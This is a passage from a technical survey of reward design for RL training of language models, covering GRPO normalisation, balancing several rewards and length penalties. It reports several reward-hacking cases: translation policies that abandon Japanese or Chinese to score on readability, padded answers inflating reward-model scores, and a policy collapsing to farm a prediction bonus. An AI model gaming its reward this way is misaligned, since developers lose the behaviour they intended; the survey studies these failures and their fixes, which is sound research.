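The problem arises when every attempt in a group fails. The task reward is then the same for all of them, and only the bonus varies. Writing $s_i$ for the unscaled bonus and $\sigma_s$ for its standard deviation in the group, the advantage is

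$$A_i = \frac{\lambda(s_i - \bar s)}{\lambda\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}.$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ cancels, so making the bonus smaller doesn't weaken its effect in these groups. The result holds as long as the bonus accounts for most of the spread. (A penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions also contributed, but runs with the penalty and no bonus never collapsed.)

Wang's code made the amplification worse by pooling all the steps of a group's four attempts, up to 200 values, to compute the mean and standard deviation. This raises the largest possible advantage from 1.5 to about 14. In groups where every attempt failed, advantages reached magnitudes of 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 without dividing by the standard deviation.

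The policy learned to make its surroundings predictable. It could predict familiar places more easily, but staying in them completed fewer tasks. This produced more groups of failures, which gave the bonus still more influence. In the main run, on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the success rate peaked at 34% at training step 25, began to fall around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. By the end, predictions were perfect and every attempt lasted the full 50 steps. A collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter policy repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21% for a healthy one. It looked better behaved by one measure, because it made far fewer invalid moves.

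All eleven runs that kept this bonus under ordinary group normalisation collapsed. They covered three model sizes, several group sizes and two environments, the second of which was a simulated online shop. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and final success rates were 1%, 0% and 1%. The next table compares some of the remedies on the 4-billion-parameter model, using one random seed. It gives the average of the last six checks during training and the result of a larger test on 140 games.

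| Reward and normalisation | Last six checks | 140 games |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward, divided | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Task reward and bonus, divided | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Task reward and bonus, undivided | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| Task reward, undivided | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Task reward and bonus, divided, all-failure groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |

Removing only the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse and brought success back to the baseline. The bonus still had no measurable benefit, since the run with neither the division nor the bonus scored at least as well. Dropping groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, but left the success rate somewhat below the baseline. Removing the division after a collapse left the success rate at zero, because the policy gets no task reward to learn from when every attempt in a group fails.

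Training with the same bonus did not collapse under PPO, with a baseline made from the other responses' mean, or with batch-wide normalisation. It did collapse under an algorithm that grouped the steps differently but still divided by the group's standard deviation. This suggests that this division caused the collapse, rather than normalisation in general. A random bonus with the same variance cut the success rate to 23% but didn't cause a permanent collapse, presumably because the policy couldn't learn to control it.

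Wang, the study's only author, registered its predictions before the runs finished, in a form that outsiders can check. Some were wrong, including that the largest model would collapse last. Most of the tests used one random seed, and all the main experiments used Qwen3 models and this one kind of bonus. The collapse rates may not carry over to other models, but the cancellation of $\lambda$ is simple algebra and applies to any small bonus.

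A developer might add a bonus of 0.01 for good formatting to a 0/1 reward for correct answers, keeping the bonus small so that formatting can never compete with correctness. In a group of eight responses with four correct, the bonus adds about 0.02 to a response's normalised lead over an unformatted one. If all eight are wrong and only one is well formatted, the same bonus gives that response a lead of 2.8, about 150 times as much. On the hardest prompts, the developer would therefore be training mainly for formatting. Bounding the bonus, as PAR does with its reward, does not prevent this, because the division removes the bound's effect on scale. The same problem affects the balance between several full-sized rewards, which the next section covers.

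### The case for the divisor

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend dividing by the reward's standard deviation as a way of choosing a suitable step size for each prompt. Long steps are riskier where the slope changes quickly, so a standard rule in optimisation makes the step size inversely proportional to this rate of change, called the *curvature*. For 0/1 rewards, they prove that a prompt's curvature near the current policy is at most a constant times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the standard deviation of its reward. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives longer steps on prompts that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails, where the curvature is lower.

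Under the proof's assumptions, GRPO has a better guaranteed rate of convergence than the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation if that standard deviation, averaged over prompts and over training, is below 0.4. If every prompt had the same success rate, that rate would have to be below 20% or above 80% to meet this condition. The assumptions include a simplified policy, exact gradients, one correct answer per prompt, and updates that don't interfere across prompts. The proof doesn't cover cases where the reward is wrong.

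In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two sets of mathematics problems, group normalisation beat both undivided rewards and batch-wide normalisation. The gains appeared in the middle of training, when success rates differed most between prompts, and were clearest on harder problems. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable.

Ge and colleagues also propose a variant that samples prompts in proportion to the standard deviation of their rewards and then divides by it. The two effects cancel on average, so the expected update again follows the plain success rate, without the difficulty bias. This variant still performed slightly better on the larger model.

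The defence and Wang's collapses are compatible, as Wang notes. In Ge and colleagues' experiments, responses in a group differ in reward only because some are correct and others are not, so the standard deviation carries information about the task. In Wang's groups of failed responses, it measured only differences in the bonus. With a learned reward model, it measures a mixture of quality, noise and superficial features that varies from prompt to prompt.

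Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch is a compromise, since it controls the overall size of the updates without enlarging small reward differences on individual prompts. It still worked with Wang's bonus, and it gave the best accuracy in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* when combined with subtracting the group mean. Ge and colleagues' results on the smaller model favour group normalisation, but they used a reliable answer check, which left little room for superficial features to affect the reward.

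## Balancing several rewards so that the easy one does not dominate

Developers often reward several things at once, such as a correct answer, a required format and a length below some limit. The usual method adds these rewards together and gives GRPO the total as a single score. The policy then learns mostly from the reward that varies most between responses, or from the one that is easiest to earn, which may not be the reward that matters most to the developer.

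### The reward that varies most

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how closely GRPO's advantage follows each reward in a sum. Write $\sigma_i$ for the standard deviation of reward $R_i$, $\sigma$ for that of the total, and $X_i$ for the sum of $R_i$'s covariances with the other rewards. For a very large group,

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}.$$

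For uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is $\sigma_i/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the summed reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 5 and 1, their correlations with the advantage are 0.98 and 0.20, so the second has little effect on the update. Dr. GRPO has the same correlations, because the division by $\sigma$ that it omits rescales every reward's contribution equally.

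The remedy in MO-GRPO is to normalise each of the $K$ rewards within the group and then add the results:

$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_i)}{\mathrm{std}(R_i)}$$

Each uncorrelated reward now has a correlation of $1/\sqrt K$ with the advantage, or 0.71 for two rewards, whatever its original scale.

The next table adds a second reward to the four-response example. An answer earns 1 if it has at most 200 tokens and 0 otherwise.

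| Response | Quality score | Length reward | Advantage, summed first | Advantage, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reader's rank 2) | 1.0 | 1 | −0.32 | +0.14 |
| B (rank 1) | 1.5 | 1 | −0.11 | +0.32 |
| C (rank 4) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.39 |
| D (rank 3, padded) | 6.0 | 0 | +1.40 | −0.07 |

With separate normalisation, the advantages match the reader's order. No cap or curve applied to the reward model's score alone could put D below B. The length reward adds the information needed to do this, and normalisation gives it enough weight to change the order. Multiplying the length reward by 5.6 before adding the rewards would have produced the same order, so separate normalisation in effect chooses the weights automatically for each prompt.

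### Translations that stopped being Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a *bandit* problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. The test had 50 options and three rewards. Each reward reflected the same hidden value of the chosen option, with added noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1 respectively, and the second also subtracted a tenth of the first. GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned the two less variable rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three and reached a higher total reward sooner.

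This test suits the method because the most variable reward is also the noisiest. For a policy that picks at random, normalising each reward separately improves the combined reward's signal-to-noise ratio about sevenfold. If the least variable reward were mostly noise, normalising it would lower that ratio.

The translation experiment used more realistic rewards. Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, is a neural network's estimate of how well a translation matches a human one. The other, jReadability, measures how easy a Japanese text is to read, and its scores varied about three times as much as BLEURT's. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with the untrained model's. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

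| Training | BLEURT | jReadability | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The GRPO policy avoided difficult Japanese words until it stopped writing Japanese. It answered one request with a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. The same thing happened when the Llama model translated into Chinese with a different readability measure. After training, 68.7% of outputs were not in Chinese with GRPO and 70.7% with Dr. GRPO, compared with 5.6% with MO-GRPO and 14.7% before training.

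MO-GRPO also had the highest win rates on the other two models, but its scores on the two training rewards don't explain those win rates. On Qwen2.5-3B, BLEURT stayed at 0.67 and readability rose only from 0.66 to 0.67, yet the judge preferred the trained model 88.8% of the time. No people judged the translations, so it is unclear why the judge preferred the trained model's.

Two further runs prevented the failure in other ways. A large penalty for writing in the wrong language cut GRPO's non-Chinese outputs to 1.2% and raised its win rate from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0% with the same penalty. Normalising each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation from older data also prevented reward hacking. The important step is therefore to put the rewards on comparable scales, which does not require group statistics.

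Separate normalisation works less well when the rewards conflict. In a test on general instructions, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that favours long answers with a reward for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised the reward-model score but lowered the length score, while MO-GRPO barely changed either. They consider this the right outcome for two conflicting goals, but it could also mean that the policy learned very little. When two rewards have correlation $\rho$, the correlation between each reward and MO-GRPO's advantage is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, which approaches zero as $\rho$ approaches −1.

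### Different totals with the same advantage

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA proposed the same separate normalisation in *GDPO*, followed by a second normalisation of the summed advantages over the whole batch. The second step keeps updates from growing as developers add rewards. They argue first that summing the rewards loses information. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards.

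| Total rewards of the two responses | Advantages, summed first | Advantages, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

A response that earns both rewards should be reinforced more strongly than one that earns only one, but GRPO treats the two cases alike. (The table omits the batch step, which doesn't make the two cases equal again.) *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves more generally that summing rewards before normalising them gives the same advantages to all combinations of rewards with the same weighted totals.

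This second kind of merging may not be a fault. If the weights express what the developer wants, responses with equal totals should get equal advantages. Separate normalisation doesn't always give them different advantages either. Liu and colleagues give the example of three responses that each total 1, two by earning the first reward and one by earning the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. They expect GDPO to give nonzero advantages, but the two rewards' normalised values are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero.

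The experimental evidence for GDPO is stronger. In the first task, models called software tools and received a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. Averaged over five runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. On the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's gains were 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in correct format. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a newer version of the benchmark and also found GDPO ahead on both measures for both models.

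GRPO without the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy on the smaller model but never learned the format, scoring 0%, probably because the correctness reward has a wider range than the format reward. Without dividing by the standard deviation, prompts on which only the format varies contribute little, and the correctness reward dominates the batch. The division amplifies small differences, which did a lot of harm in Wang's groups of failed attempts but helped here because the format reward measured something the developers wanted.

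In the mathematics task, a response received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
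| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for every model, but all the trained models were less accurate than before training. On the smallest model, both methods earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. GDPO later recovered most of the loss, whereas GRPO's correctness started to decline again after about 400 steps. On easier benchmarks, the two methods were often within a point of each other. Separate normalisation therefore improved the trade-off but did not stop the model from learning the easy length reward first.

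### Paying the easy reward only after the hard one

Liu and colleagues tried giving the length reward a smaller weight when training the 7-billion-parameter model, while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points. The model clearly began to write longer answers only when the weight fell to 0.25.

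The length reward can dominate partly because, on some prompts, every answer is wrong and only length varies. Under GRPO the weight on length then cancels, as it did for Wang's prediction bonus. Under GDPO the weight doesn't cancel, but even a small one shortens the answers because no other reward on these prompts opposes it. The policy can also shorten almost any answer, while it can solve a hard problem only occasionally.

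*Gating* makes the easy reward conditional on the hard one:

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the mathematics task, a response earns the length reward only if its answer is correct. A short wrong answer, which used to earn as much as a long correct one, now earns nothing. If all the answers to a prompt are wrong, all the rewards are zero and the prompt produces no update. Previously, the length reward alone determined the update for such prompts.

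With gating, GDPO's accuracy on the AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but the share of responses over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO reached 53.3% accuracy, with 29.2% of responses over the limit. The AIME has only 30 problems, so a two-point lead over the untrained model is weak evidence, but the reductions in overlong responses are too large to doubt. The weights also worked as intended after gating, since lowering the length weight steadily loosened the limit.

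The gate does not help when every answer is correct, because the length reward is again the only one that varies. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes this problem for a reward that shrinks slightly with each reasoning token, and solves it by removing the division by the standard deviation.

Two other methods enforce a priority after normalisation. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) combines the advantages so that a secondary reward can't lift a response that scores poorly on the main reward above one that scores well on it. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, used a veto to train an agent that talks with simulated dementia patients. The veto gave any conversation with a serious safety violation a fixed negative advantage, regardless of its other scores. Adding it to GDPO cut violations from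 7.6% to 2.8% of conversations and lowered the quality of care slightly, from 0.74 to 0.72. In a version with two further changes, the veto cut violations from 6.8% to 2.1% without lowering quality.

### Adding log-sigmoids as a logical AND

A gate needs a threshold and a decision about which reward comes first. Wang and colleagues offer a smoother alternative that treats the rewards symmetrically, based on the log-sigmoid transform described earlier. They transform each reward separately and add the results:

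$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}) = \log \prod_i \sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$$

Each factor is the estimated probability that the response beats the reference on one property, such as helpfulness. If the judgements of the different properties are independent for a given prompt and response, the product is the probability that the response beats the reference on all of them, so adding the transformed rewards acts as a logical AND.

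In one numerical example, a balanced response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, while a lopsided one has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. The raw scores, measured from the references, add up to 4.39 for both responses, so training on the sum doesn't favour either. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 for the balanced response and about 0.45 for the lopsided one. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy under the transformed rewards multiplies the odds of the balanced response against the lopsided one by about 1.8.

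Wang and colleagues tested this with helpfulness and harmlessness rewards. They counted a response as a win only if it scored above the starting model's median on both. The transformed sum produced more wins than the best of nine weighted sums of raw rewards. It also did better without any training, when they sampled up to 191 responses from the starting model and kept the one with the highest combined reward. That setting leaves less room for reward hacking, so the gain probably came from requiring both properties rather than from flattening high scores. The test favours the transformed sum, since a win also requires both properties.

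The reference scores serve as weights. Lowering the reference for one property makes its reward level off sooner, which leaves more of the training signal to the other. But the logical AND works only if the reward models make different mistakes. If the helpfulness and harmlessness models both overrate padding, a padded answer satisfies both.

### What equal influence costs

Normalising rewards separately ignores how much influence each one should have. Suppose the second reward in the four-response example gives 1 for a bulleted list instead of for brevity, and only C, the worst answer, contains one. C's advantage is −0.69 if the rewards are summed before normalisation, but +0.61 if they are normalised separately, while A and B get −0.86 and −0.68. The separately normalised update therefore trains the policy to write lists and pad its answers. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal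 weights are unsuitable when goals differ in importance or reward models differ in reliability.

Liu and colleagues' coding experiment suggests a milder form of this drawback. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward for passing tests and a gated length reward, and in a second version added a reward for running without errors. With two rewards, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points above GRPO's on four benchmarks. With three, the two methods' pass rates were within a point of each other, though GDPO had fewer overlong answers and fewer errors. Adding the third reward to GDPO cut the share of programs with errors on every benchmark but also lowered every pass rate by 0.2 to 3.3 points.

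*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) reports a clearer failure from training a search agent with five rewards, which covered answer accuracy, support from sources, cost, redundancy and unnecessary actions. Verma built a variant of per-reward normalisation, also abbreviated GDPO but separate from NVIDIA's method, and ran four versions of it. None beat a single summed reward in which the behavioural terms depended on correctness. Verma attributes this to correlation between the rewards. A thorough search finds better answers but costs more, so the normalised terms partly cancelled each other. The evidence is weaker than four completed runs would provide, because one run was unstable and another ran out of memory.

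Positively correlated rewards cause the opposite problem, because normalising each reward separately counts what they share more than once. Gating adds to this double counting, since a gated length reward also depends on correctness. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) tried to correct it by removing the correlations before summing. In tool-calling runs with three and four rewards, this raised the training reward by almost 4% compared with GDPO but did not improve accuracy on held-out tasks.

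The correction can also make a reward's weight negative. With initial weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens to the lower-weighted reward once the correlation between the two exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics run where correctness and format were almost perfectly correlated, the policy was in effect rewarded for breaking the format, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes another correction for correlated rewards, but combining it with GDPO only multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same positive number.

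Zheng and colleagues point out that GDPO leaves an imbalance even among uncorrelated rewards. It gives each reward equal influence in groups where that reward varies, but some rewards vary in many more groups than others. With four responses per prompt, a 0/1 reward that the policy earns half the time varies in 88% of groups, while one earned 2% of the time varies in only 8%. Their method, DARA, multiplies each reward's advantages by $\sqrt{\pi_{\max}/\pi_k}$, up to a cap, where $\pi_k$ is the share of groups in which reward $k$ varies and $\pi_{\max}$ is the largest such share. In tool calling, the format reward reached 0.8 after about 15 steps with DARA, 19 with GDPO and 34 with GRPO. DARA's final accuracy was within a point of GDPO's.

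DARA gives more weight to rewards that rarely vary, whatever the reason. A reward that the policy earns 98% of the time varies as rarely as one it earns 2% of the time, so DARA also upweights an easy reward that the policy has almost mastered.

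## Penalising or correcting for length directly

The methods above set how much weight a length reward gets, but they don't determine what form it should take or whether it can do harm. Length penalties fall outside the class of added rewards that are proven to leave the best policy unchanged.

### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

In older reinforcement learning research, "reward shaping" referred more narrowly to giving a learner extra rewards along the way to guide it towards a distant goal. These rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) describes how Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent in 1998 to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

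Ng, Harada and Russell identified a safe form in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and pay the learner for each move from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and each move adds one token. Over a response of $T$ tokens, the intermediate potentials cancel:

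$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If every finished response has a potential of zero, the shaping terms sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on the prompt, so shaping adds the same amount to every response to a prompt and doesn't change their ranking. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in tasks of finite length, the only requirement on the potential is that it is zero at the end. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling can make a worse policy optimal.

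Length can serve as a potential. If $\gamma = 1$ and $\Phi$ is $-\alpha$ times the number of tokens so far, each token before the last reduces the reward by $\alpha$, and the last token adds back the total deducted. An ordinary length penalty makes the same deductions but never adds them back.

The refund makes potential-based shaping useless against padding. In the four-response example, the padded response D would still score 4.5 more than B, the reader's favourite. Under GRPO, which uses only a response's total reward, the shaping cancels out. With other algorithms, a good potential can speed up learning and a poor one can slow it down. Wiewiora (2011) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that for Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, the shaping has the same effect as adding $\Phi$ to the initial estimates.

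*Length Value Model* (2026) proposes using a pretrained model of response length as the potential when training language models. This gives the policy feedback at every token without rewarding short answers as such. The paper recommends keeping the length model fixed, because the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover a potential that changes along with the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping*, however, cites a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that changing potentials are safe too. The two positions are compatible, because the potentials cancel as long as each state's potential is the same when the response enters the state and when it leaves. This holds if one version of the model scores the whole response.

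A length penalty is meant to change which policy is best, because the best policy under the raw score pads its answers, so no theorem rules out harm from a badly chosen penalty. The penalty's effect depends on its size and shape.

### Common forms of length penalty

The simplest version charges a fixed price per token:

$$r' = r - \alpha L(y),$$

where $L(y)$ is the number of tokens in the response. The experiments in *ODIN* used this form and treated $\alpha$ as a constant to tune. Singhal and colleagues had earlier tied the price to the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$:

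$$r' = r - \sigma\,\frac{L(y)}{N},$$

with $N$ a length that the developer sets. This keeps the penalty in proportion if one reward model's scores are more spread out than another's. But the spread of the rewards doesn't show how much of that spread comes from length. As *ODIN* points out, removing the correlation with length also requires the covariance between reward and length, which keeps changing as the policy changes.

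Reasoning models need room to think, so their developers often charge only for extreme length. DAPO, the training recipe that introduced Clip-Higher, adds a term that stays at zero until a response comes within a buffer $L_{\text{buf}}$ of the limit $L_{\max}$:

$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 0 & L \le L_{\max}-L_{\text{buf}} \\ \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{buf}})-L}{L_{\text{buf}}} & L_{\max}-L_{\text{buf}} < L \le L_{\max} \\ -1 & L > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

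With a limit of 20,480 tokens and a buffer of 4,096, the first 16,384 tokens are free.

The developers of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, instead compared each response with the others in its group. They computed

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{L_i - L_{\text{shortest}}}{L_{\text{longest}} - L_{\text{shortest}}}$$

and added $\lambda_i$ to the reward of a correct answer and $\min(0,\lambda_i)$ to that of a wrong one. The shortest correct answer gains 0.5 and the longest loses 0.5. A wrong answer can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short, which makes this a partial version of the gating described earlier. Because the formula uses only the range within the group, it has the same weakness as group normalisation. If the shortest answer has 1,000 tokens and the longest 1,010, their length rewards still differ by a full point. The developers switched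 the penalty on only after an initial phase of training, since it could slow early learning.

Hard truncation penalises length without an explicit penalty term. Generation stops at the limit, and a mathematics solution that has not reached its answer by then loses the entire reward, whether its reasoning was sound but unfinished or just rambling. DAPO makes this cutoff less abrupt with a penalty that increases gradually with length.

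### The four responses with a length penalty

The table applies two penalties to the earlier example. The first subtracts 0.0125 per token. The second is a threshold penalty shaped like DAPO's but scaled up to suit the reward model. It is zero up to 300 tokens, then rises linearly to 5.5 at 600. The advantages are not divided by the standard deviation.

| Response | Tokens | Raw reward | Reward after linear penalty | Advantage, linear | Advantage, threshold |
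|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reader's rank 2) | 120 | 1.0 | −0.50 | +0.59 | +0.38 |
| B (rank 1) | 180 | 1.5 | −0.75 | +0.34 | +0.88 |
| C (rank 4) | 90 | −0.5 | −1.63 | −0.53 | −1.13 |
| D (rank 3, padded) | 600 | 6.0 | −1.50 | −0.41 | −0.13 |

The linear penalty discourages D, but it also puts A above B, even though B is the better response. B's reward-model score is only 0.5 higher than A's, and the penalty subtracts 0.75 more from B because it is 60 tokens longer.

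No value of the per-token penalty $\alpha$ would rank B first, because B beats D only if $\alpha$ is above 0.0107 and beats A only if $\alpha$ is below 0.0083. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.0116 makes reward and length uncorrelated within the group but still puts A first, so removing the correlation with length does not guarantee a correct ranking.

The threshold penalty produces the same ranking as the reader because it deducts nothing from A, B or C. Choosing the threshold depends on knowing that good answers to this prompt stay under 300 tokens. For a prompt that needs 600 tokens, the same setting would deduct 5.5 points from a complete answer.

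Mistakes in the length penalty have a larger effect when the KL penalty is weak. With a per-token length penalty $\alpha$ and a KL coefficient $\beta$, each extra token multiplies a response's odds at the penalised optimum by $e^{-\alpha/\beta}$. This factor is 0.54 when $\alpha = 0.0125$ and $\beta = 0.02$. If two answers have equal raw scores and one is ten tokens longer, the optimum shifts the odds by a factor of about 500 towards the shorter one, although real runs stop well short of that optimum.

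### Policies trained with a penalty

The length penalties in Singhal and colleagues' experiments and in *ODIN* had mixed results, as described earlier.

In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared their method, EPPO, with alternatives that included a length penalty. They define a layer's *energy loss* as the drop in the summed absolute values of its activations from input to output. In the model's final layer, this drop grows during PPO, and it grows most on responses that GPT-4 identifies as reward hacking. EPPO subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to how far the final layer's drop has moved from its value in the starting model. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that EPPO won and lost against three policies on Llama3-8B, with GPT-4 as the judge; the rest were ties.

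| Opponent | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 76–7 | 78–10 | 68–12 | 66–13 |
| PPO with length penalty | 69–9 | 52–18 | 58–16 | 46–22 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 59–11 | 46–21 | 51–20 | 57–18 |

The policy with a length penalty did better against EPPO than plain PPO did on all four test sets, which suggests that the penalty improved quality. The policy with a KL penalty did better still, except on summaries. This evidence is indirect because the table doesn't compare the penalised policies with plain PPO. The length penalty was also a baseline, which the experimenters had less reason to tune than their own method. EPPO's lead also suggests that much of what went wrong in these runs was unrelated to length.

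### Estimating the bias before subtracting it

A fixed price per token assumes that the bias is linear and that someone knows its size. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate it from data instead. They treat a score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(L(y))$$

The method estimates $b$ at a given length by averaging the scores of all responses of similar length, then subtracts that average from each response's score. Suppose answers of about 90, 120, 180 and 600 tokens average 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 5.9. The corrected scores are 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B, −1.1 for C and 0.1 for D, which gives the same ranking as the reader's: B, A, D, C. D's original score of 6.0 counts for little because other answers of its length score nearly as much.

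A refined version replaces the plain average with *locally weighted regression*, which fits a short line around each length and gives distant points and outliers less weight. Calibrating 300,000 responses took 30 seconds on one processor, and the method needs no retraining.

Across 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one is known to be better, the average correlation between score and length was 0.29 in magnitude. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character reduced it to 0.21, and the regression reduced it to 0.02. Huang and colleagues raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points by applying the fixed penalty and then the regression. When they used reward models to rank chatbots, the fixed penalty had no effect with one reward model and made the ranking worse with another, because reward models' scores have different scales.

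The corrected rewards were used to pick the best and worst of five sampled answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the models were then trained on those pairs with DPO rather than reinforcement learning. Compared with using raw rewards, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B and 7 points for Gemma2-9B. The fixed penalty achieved most of that gain.

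The method's main assumption is that the average true reward is the same at every answer length. If long answers are better on average, subtracting the local mean removes that advantage along with the bias. The averages also pool answers to different prompts, as ODIN's correlation term does.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, build the correction into the reward model's training. They first train an ordinary reward model without correcting its length bias, then train a small network to predict its rewards from length alone. Finally, they train the reward model on human preferences with an extra term that pushes the correlation between its rewards and the small network's predictions towards zero. During this stage they also keep updating the small network, alternating between the two models in blocks of eight steps.

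The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened or, in some cases, fell slightly. A linear penalty steep enough for the first part would penalise long answers too heavily. The bend at 100 tokens probably reflects the short dialogue replies in the training data, but the non-linearity is a general reason to doubt a fixed penalty per token.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the correction reduced accuracy from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where people preferred the longer answer and raised it from 56.9% to 65.7% where they preferred the shorter one, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. Zhao and colleagues then used the reward model to choose the best of eight answers, and separately to relabel 8,000 preference pairs for DPO. The DPO model's average answer length fell from 254 to 174 tokens, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%, compared with 57.7% for a linear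 penalty. They avoided PPO because it is resource-intensive and sensitive to settings, so this correction, too, has not been tested in a setting where a policy could learn to exploit new weaknesses during training.

### Letting the prompt decide

Both of these methods apply the same correction to every prompt. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right correction depends on the question. A request to explain something as if to a five-year-old calls for detail, while a question about what makes garlic spicy calls for a short reply. Their reward model, ALBM, splits the score into quality and length as ODIN does, but puts some of the length score back:

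$$r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + w(x)\,r^L(x,y)$$

A third output of the network computes the weight $w(x)$ from the prompt alone.

Bu and colleagues ran the most direct test of a bias-estimating correction discussed here, because they trained policies with PPO on the corrected reward. They used Vicuna-7B and the WebGPT data, and GPT-4o compared each policy with one trained on an ordinary reward model. "Balanced data" refers to reward-model training data in which longer and shorter answers win equally often.

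| Reward model | Accuracy on test pairs | Policy's average length | Wins–losses against ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 198 | 16–50 |
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 125 | 25–45 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 206 | 28–31 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 228 | 37–28 |

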